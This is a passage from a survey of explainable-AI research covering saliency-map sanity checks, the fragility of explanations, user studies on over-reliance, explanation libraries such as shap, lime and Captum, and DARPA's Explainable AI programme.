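Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the standard images made methods likely to fail the checks. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A correct map for a trained network should highlight it. The map for an untrained network may highlight it too, because the network has nothing else to respond to, so similar maps would not be evidence about the method.

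Some tests used tasks in which the correct saliency map would differ from an untrained network's. In one, each picture paired two photographs, such as a cup of espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for a trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. The plain gradient did the same, so this test gave no reason to prefer either method.

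The reply shows that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. But it doesn't make the method safe for ordinary photographs, where a user can't tell whether a sharp outline comes from the network's decision or from the picture. The two results are also compatible, because Nie and colleagues had found that training determines which patches get through, and a network trained on pairs may have learned to filter out the irrelevant photograph.

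Test results can also depend on the network's design, so a published pass or fail for a method may not carry over to a different network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomised the weights of three object detectors and scored by eye how much the maps changed for 15 detections. Higher scores mean greater sensitivity to the weights. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN, while Integrated Gradients scored 7, 5 and 5 on the same detectors. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs for guided backpropagation to modify, so on that network the method is the same as the ordinary gradient.

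### Explanations that change when the prediction does not

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) compared two digit classifiers that coded pixels differently but always made the same predictions. One used values from 0 to 1, and the other used values from −1 to 0 and had its first layer adjusted to compensate. Gradients and guided backpropagation gave the same maps for both classifiers, but gradient × input, LRP, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different maps.

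Integrated Gradients produces different maps for the two codings because its baseline of zero means black in the first and white in the second, so each map compares the digit with a different reference. Using a black baseline in both codings removed the discrepancy, but Kindermans and colleagues found other shifts of the input for which a black baseline also failed.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) found pairs of pictures that look identical to a person and get the same label from the model, but whose explanations differ greatly. Using 512 ImageNet photographs, they found this problem with gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. With influence functions, the list of most influential training examples could also change while the prediction stayed the same.

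An unstable explanation can still be faithful to the model. If the network's output curves sharply, the gradient differs between nearby points, so a faithful map of it must differ too. But people rarely use a saliency map to learn the gradient at one exact point. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy, and who needs the highlighted area to stay in the same place when the scan changes imperceptibly.

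### Known answers and theoretical limits

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by planting features in the data so that they know what a correct explanation should show, as the TCAV paper did with captions. Dembinsky and colleagues planted shortcuts in pictures of clothing, so they could test each network on the clothing alone and on the shortcut alone. A network that is right for 80% of the clothing-only pictures and 30% of the shortcut-only ones relies mainly on the clothing. Training that made maps agree better with the clothing did not reliably make them more faithful in deletion-style tests.

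Theory suggests that some explanations would have little value even if they were perfectly faithful. Günther and colleagues proved that a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. It doesn't rule out any pattern of predictions on other inputs, because the function's slope can change immediately away from the input being explained.

A limit on how fast the function bends changes this. Suppose an applicant with an income of 35 thousand scores 2.5 and needs 3, and the gradient is 0.1 per thousand. If the second derivative never exceeds 0.005 in size, raising income by h thousand gives a score of at least

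2.5 + 0.1h − 0.0025h²

For h = 6, this is 3.01, so the applicant can be sure that an income of 41 thousand is enough, but the gradient gives no guarantee without the limit.

Anchors have the same weakness if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. A rule with 95% precision allows exceptions in 5% of the cases it covers, and a deep enough tree can put those exceptions anywhere, including on the next case the user cares about. Limiting the depth makes anchors informative. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations may still help a developer explore data or look for bugs. For legal or safety-critical uses, they recommend accompanying the explanation with a guarantee of the model's stability.

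### How people explain things to each other

Tim Miller's 2017 review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller thought researchers had been relying on their own intuitions to design explanations. The review reported that people prefer explanations that contrast what happened with an alternative, which makes counterfactuals appealing. People also pick one or two causes from a long list and ignore the rest. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities, so "most people like you default" is a weak explanation unless it comes with a reason. They treat explanation as a conversation, in which the explainer takes into account what the listener already knows.

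By the standards in Miller's findings, a chart of 30 SHAP values is a poor explanation, and LIME's short list is closer to what people want. But those findings describe the explanations people give and accept, which may not help them understand a model correctly. A short list omits information, and readers have to trust the person or method that chose the items.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

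In 2018, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people do better with a simple model whose workings they can see. In their first experiment, 1,250 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. The model used either two features or eight, and workers saw either its weights or only its output. Another group had no model. For each apartment, workers with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw the prediction, then gave their own estimate.

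Workers who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow its advice any more closely. Seeing the weights also made people worse at noticing when the model was badly wrong. For example, the model's price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was far too high, and people who saw only the model's output were more likely to correct the price. The researchers' explanation was that the weights overloaded people with information, so they paid less attention to the odd apartment.

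The full series of experiments had 3,800 participants, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so the finding is more solid than most in this field. It also shows that a person can understand how a model calculates and still fail to notice that the calculation makes no sense for a particular case, although many papers treat these two abilities as one. However, the participants were not property experts, and a professional might have spotted the extra bathrooms immediately.

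### Advice about deceptive reviews

Lai and Tan (2018) chose a task that people are bad at, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half of the reviews were genuine, and paid writers made up the other half. Without help, online workers classified 51.1% correctly, about the same as guessing, while a linear classifier got about 87% right. Each condition had 80 workers, who judged 20 reviews each.

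Highlighting the words that influenced the classifier's answer, without showing the answer, improved people's accuracy only slightly. Showing the answer along with a statement that the classifier was highly accurate raised people's accuracy to 74.6%. Showing the answer with highlighted words instead of the statement worked about as well.

The highlights therefore seem to have worked mainly by making people more willing to accept the classifier's answer. This helped because the classifier was much better than the workers, who would have done better still by always agreeing with it. The same effect would do harm if the classifier were wrong more often.

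### Data scientists and their tools

Experts can also misinterpret explanations. Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists as they used SHAP and additive models from the InterpretML package on income data with planted faults, such as missing ages filled in with the average. They then surveyed 197 more. Few participants could describe accurately what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much, in some cases because the tools were popular and publicly available. Some took the existence of a chart as evidence that the model was ready to use.

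There were few interviews, and neither the interviews nor the survey included a comparison group working without the tools, so the study can't show whether SHAP made people worse at finding faults. It does show that people can miss a fault because they misread a curve, even a readable one.

### User studies since 2020

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people working with an AI system about as accurate as they were. Participants judged reviews and answered law-school admission questions. People working with the system did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not improve results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. This fits Lai and Tan's result and suggests that the large improvement they found depended on a classifier more accurate than its users.

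Explanations can reduce such over-reliance when they make an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. When the mazes were hard, explanations that made the AI's answer easier to check made people less likely to accept a wrong one. Explanations made little difference for easy mazes, which people could check themselves. Most attributions don't offer this kind of check, because knowing which words influenced a classifier doesn't reveal whether a review is genuine.

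A 2024 analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and showing people explanations made no significant difference. An average over such varied tasks can hide cases like the hard mazes.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) asked 1,150 people to predict image classifiers' answers after studying examples with or without saliency maps. The maps helped people discover that a classifier of huskies and wolves relied on the background, and learn how another classifier told leaves apart. They didn't help people understand why an ImageNet network confused two kinds of fox. The saliency methods' scores on standard faithfulness tests were poor predictors of which maps helped people most.

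## Software libraries and the DARPA research programme

Most people who use LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM install a library instead of programming the method from its paper. The library supplies default settings, ready-made charts and a standard way to call each method. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that one method often can't show everything a user needs to know about a model, which is why many libraries collect several. A shared interface lets a data scientist try several methods on the same model by changing a few lines of code.

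### How software shapes an explanation

Libraries also set defaults for choices that a method leaves open. SHAP values, for example, depend on the background cases that fill in missing features. If a user passes a whole table to the shap package's general interface, the software by default keeps at most 100 rows as the background. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0 of 28 May 2026 began logging a message when the software samples the background. Python hides messages of this level by default, so many users still won't know that only a sample was used.

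Captum, a library for neural networks, uses a baseline of zeros for Integrated Gradients if the user doesn't choose one. Programs often rescale photographs so that the average colour is zero. The default baseline is then a flat grey-brown image, not the black one that the method's inventors recommended.

The lime package has gained options that address some known weaknesses. According to its *Releases* page, users can choose how to divide an image, sample near the case being explained, and choose what replaces a deleted word. These options help only users who know that the defaults can mislead.

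A library may even contain a different algorithm from the paper. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from IBM's collection, AI Explainability 360. The published version of BRCG, a method that learns a short set of if-then rules, needs an integer-programming solver that many users can't afford, so IBM substituted a heuristic search. In IBM's tests, the substitute performed worse than the original but better than earlier rule-learning methods. The heuristic may also miss a rule that would improve the set, whereas the original search is guaranteed to find one if it exists.

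Programming errors can make an explanation wrong regardless of the method's theoretical guarantees. In March 2025, shap's developers fixed a bug that gave incorrect values for some tree models when data were missing. The May 2026 release fixed the GPU version, which could send a missing value down a different branch than the model did.

The scrambled Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian words that Zia and Malik found in charts came from Matplotlib, the plotting library that both lime and shap use. Matplotlib's developers rewrote its text handling in mid-2026. This fixed the default charts for Arabic and Persian, but it also reversed the text, without an error message, in all four languages for users who had adopted the usual workaround.

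### The main tools

| Tool | Introduced | Access to the model | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| lime | 2016, Ribeiro | Outputs | LIME for text, tables and images; SP-LIME |
| shap | 2017, Lundberg | Outputs; internals for faster versions | Kernel SHAP, Tree SHAP, Deep SHAP |
| DeepExplain | 2017, Ancona | TensorFlow networks | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP, occlusion |
| iNNvestigate | 2018, Alber and colleagues | Keras networks | LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad |
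| Lucid | 2018, Google | TensorFlow networks | Feature visualisation |
| Captum | 2019, Facebook | PyTorch networks | Integrated Gradients, saliency maps, SmoothGrad, influence functions |
| ELI5 | 2016, TeamHG-Memex | Outputs or weights | Model weights, LIME for text, importance by shuffling |
| Skater | By 2018, DataScience.com | Outputs; internals for networks | Seven methods, including LIME and rule lists |
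| iml | 2018, Molnar | Outputs | Partial dependence, ALE, Shapley values, surrogate trees |
| DALEX | 2018, Biecek | Outputs | Attributions, importance and effect plots |
| Alibi | 2019, Seldon | Outputs or internals | Anchors, counterfactuals, CEM, SHAP |
| AI Explainability 360 | 2019, IBM | Outputs, internals or only the data | CEM, prototypes, rule models; later LIME and SHAP |
| InterpretML | 2019, Microsoft | Outputs; also trains readable models | EBM, LIME, SHAP, partial dependence |
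| What-If Tool | 2018, Google | Outputs | Editing cases, nearest case with another outcome, fairness measures |

The network toolkits suit researchers and engineers who have the model's weights. Each is tied to a particular deep-learning framework, so framework changes can make it hard to run. Lucid, for example, was written for the first version of TensorFlow, which Google replaced in 2019. The general collections mostly serve data scientists with tabular data. Two of them, iml and DALEX, began as packages for R, a language popular with statisticians. The What-If Tool requires the least programming. A user can, for example, change an applicant's income on screen and immediately see the new prediction.

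Maintenance of the libraries varies widely. shap had three releases between November 2025 and May 2026. Captum's first main release came out in October 2019 and version 0.9.0 in April 2026, according to piwheels' *captum* page. Captum's 2025 release added influence functions and improved how it attributes language models' outputs to their prompts, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*.

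The lime package has changed much less. Its current release on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, is still 0.2.0.1, which was available by June 2020, according to Anaconda's *lime* page. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, recorded no code changes or discussion of faults in the 90 days before 11 August 2025. The package still works on many models because LIME needs only their outputs, but the standard release includes none of the fixes to LIME that researchers have proposed since mid-2020.

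### A decision tree for choosing a method

AI Explainability 360 came with a decision tree to help people choose among its methods. The user first chooses between a single fixed explanation and an interactive one, such as a dialogue, though the toolkit concentrates on fixed explanations. The user then chooses whether to explain the data or a model. For a model, the next choice is between a local and a global explanation, followed by a choice between a post-hoc explanation and a model that provides its own. The last choice is the form of the explanation, such as similar cases, important features or a surrogate.

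Arya and colleagues illustrate the tree with three people at a bank that already has a system for approving loans.

| Person | What they want | Last branches of the tree | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | To check one recommendation against similar applicants | Local, post-hoc, samples | ProtoDash, which selects representative cases |
| Rejected applicant | To learn what could change the decision | Local, post-hoc, features | CEM |
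| Executive | To check that the model is reasonable overall | Global, post-hoc, surrogate | ProfWeight |

The tree usefully starts from what a person wants to know, but its "features" branch groups together saliency maps, LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, which answer different questions. An applicant who reached that branch and chose SHAP would learn how much each feature contributed to the decision, but not what change would lead to approval.

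The tree also doesn't account for the user's access to the model. CEM and ProfWeight both need a model's internals in this toolkit, so an outside auditor couldn't use either. ProfWeight is also a doubtful choice for the executive. It uses an accurate neural network to give some training examples more weight, then retrains a simple model on them. This can make the simple model more accurate, but it doesn't ensure that the simple model's predictions match those of the model the bank is using. The paper's alternative, training BRCG on the deployed model's predictions, fits the executive's question better.

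The toolkit includes two measures of explanation quality. One, called faithfulness, replaces each feature in turn with a neutral value, which the user must choose, and records the probability of the original class. The score is the correlation between the features' importance scores and these probabilities, with its sign reversed. If features with importance scores of 3, 2 and 1 leave probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 when replaced, faithfulness is 1, the highest possible. In the "1 OR 1" example, replacing either value leaves the probability unchanged, so the correlation is undefined.

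### AI Explainability 360 in use

In *AI Explainability 360*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021) reported on the toolkit's first two years. A semiconductor manufacturer wanted a small decision tree to predict chip quality during etching. ProfWeight improved the tree's performance by about 13%. Engineers then controlled some of the tree's most important factors more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. The paper includes no comparison with a production line that kept its old settings, so other changes may have contributed to the rise.

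In another case, a company's classifier sorted customer complaints into a few hundred categories with nearly 95% accuracy, but staff distrusted it because nobody could explain its mistakes. Experts judged about 80% of CEM's explanations of these mistakes to be reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier method similar to LIME. This shows that CEM's explanations were more plausible, but not that they were more faithful to how the classifier worked.

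The best evidence comes from FICO's 2018 credit-scoring competition. IBM used BRCG to build a model with two rules of three conditions each. It was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the most accurate entries. FICO showed data scientists each entry's explanations without the model's predictions and asked them to work out what the model would predict. Their accuracy made up 70% of the score and their speed 30%, and IBM's entry came first. The test measured people's understanding directly, although it favoured models short enough to apply by hand.

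In 2020, IBM transferred the toolkit to the LF AI & Data Foundation, an open-source organisation. By September 2021, users had downloaded it from PyPI about 26,000 times.

### DARPA's programme

While companies were publishing these tools, DARPA was paying universities and companies to develop new methods and test them on people. It formulated its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website for the programme's software. The programme had three technical areas: new models and interfaces for explanation, the psychology of explanation, and evaluation.

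*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes a programme in which eleven teams built systems and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied how people understand explanations. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. The intended users were people who act on an AI system's output, not its developers.

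DARPA set two challenge problems. In data analytics, a system searches large collections of images, video and text and gives recommendations to an intelligence analyst, who has to decide which to pursue. In autonomy, an operator reviews what a drone or other autonomous system did on simulated missions, then decides which future tasks to give it. Three teams worked on both problems, five only on data analytics and three only on autonomy.

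The teams followed three broad strategies. Some modified neural networks to learn more explainable features, others built readable models, and others inferred an explanation from a black box's behaviour, as LIME does. DARPA justified the programme with a "notional" chart in which the most accurate kinds of model were the hardest to explain. The chart illustrated an assumption and plotted no measurements. Rudin, who disputes this trade-off, reprinted the chart as a fictional example.

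The company Charles River Analytics looked inside neural networks for concepts users had defined. Its system, CAMEL, added or removed each concept, observed how the output changed and built a causal model from the results. The team tried it on pedestrian detection and the Atari game Amidar. Rutgers University treated explanation as teaching and chose the few training examples most likely to lead a person to the model's conclusion. Oregon State University built an interface for people who must decide whether an AI system is ready to use. Users could search thousands of the system's decisions in a strategy game and ask for explanations of individual ones.

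### User tests and results

The evaluation plan had four conditions. People used the new system with full explanations, with partial explanations or with none, and a control group used a leading system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the first three conditions isolates the effect of the explanations. Comparing the new system without explanations to the control shows whether making the system explainable reduced its performance.

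The evaluators measured satisfaction, understanding of the system, task performance and appropriate trust separately. This improved on many earlier studies, because a person can like an explanation without understanding the system or making better decisions.

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, some 10,800 of them without supervision, for example online. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by a DARPA manager, summarised the findings:

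- People preferred systems that explained their decisions.
- Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them.
- They helped more when the AI system was wrong, and were particularly valuable for unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse.
- Results could change over time, so a single session may not predict how people will use a system later.

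The second finding matches Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments. The third is harder to reconcile with Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers too. The presentation gives no effect sizes for any of these conclusions, so it can't settle the disagreement.

Some individual projects had clearer results. Rutgers and GE Healthcare used example-based explanations for a system that detects collapsed lungs on scans. Radiologists could predict the system's answer better than they could identify the condition. This shows that the examples taught them how the system behaved, but doctors also need to know when its answer is wrong.

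Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used explanation methods to improve a classifier without needing a person to understand the explanations. Their technique, Guided Zoom, checks whether the evidence for a prediction resembles the evidence the network used for that class in training, and can change the prediction if it doesn't. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on bird species and from 87.5% to 88.9% on types of aircraft.

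A Carnegie Mellon University team used explanations to help people detect classifiers that an attacker had poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger in a picture would make them fail. As of September 2020, people using the team's tool were better at detecting these classifiers than automatic detectors alone. Another Berkeley project let people give a self-driving system written advice, which increased their trust significantly more than explanations alone. Turek reported that the advice also improved safety. More trust could have been harmful without that improvement.

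The programme began with an assumed relationship between accuracy and explainability and did not replace it with a measured one. Turek's presentation still used the chart of accuracy against explainability, still labelled notional. The programme's main software legacy is XAITK, the Explainable AI Toolkit, which collects code and other material from the teams. It includes a package from the company Kitware that makes saliency maps from a model's outputs alone.

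### Which methods people use

SHAP now appears to be far more widely used than LIME, judging by package downloads. In May 2026, pypilb's *shap* page listed 12.3 million downloads in 30 days, or about 2.9 million a week. That is roughly 25 times the weekly downloads of lime, which depscope.dev put at about 113,000 in the same month.

Download counts don't measure the number of users, because automated systems may install the same package many times a day and other libraries install shap as a component. They also miss some use of SHAP, because the boosted-tree programs XGBoost and LightGBM can calculate Tree SHAP values without the shap package. The gap between shap and lime is much smaller on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users can star projects. In May 2026 shap had about 25,000 stars, and a year earlier lime had about 11,900. Stars accumulate over a project's lifetime, so they may overstate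 current interest in an older package such as lime.
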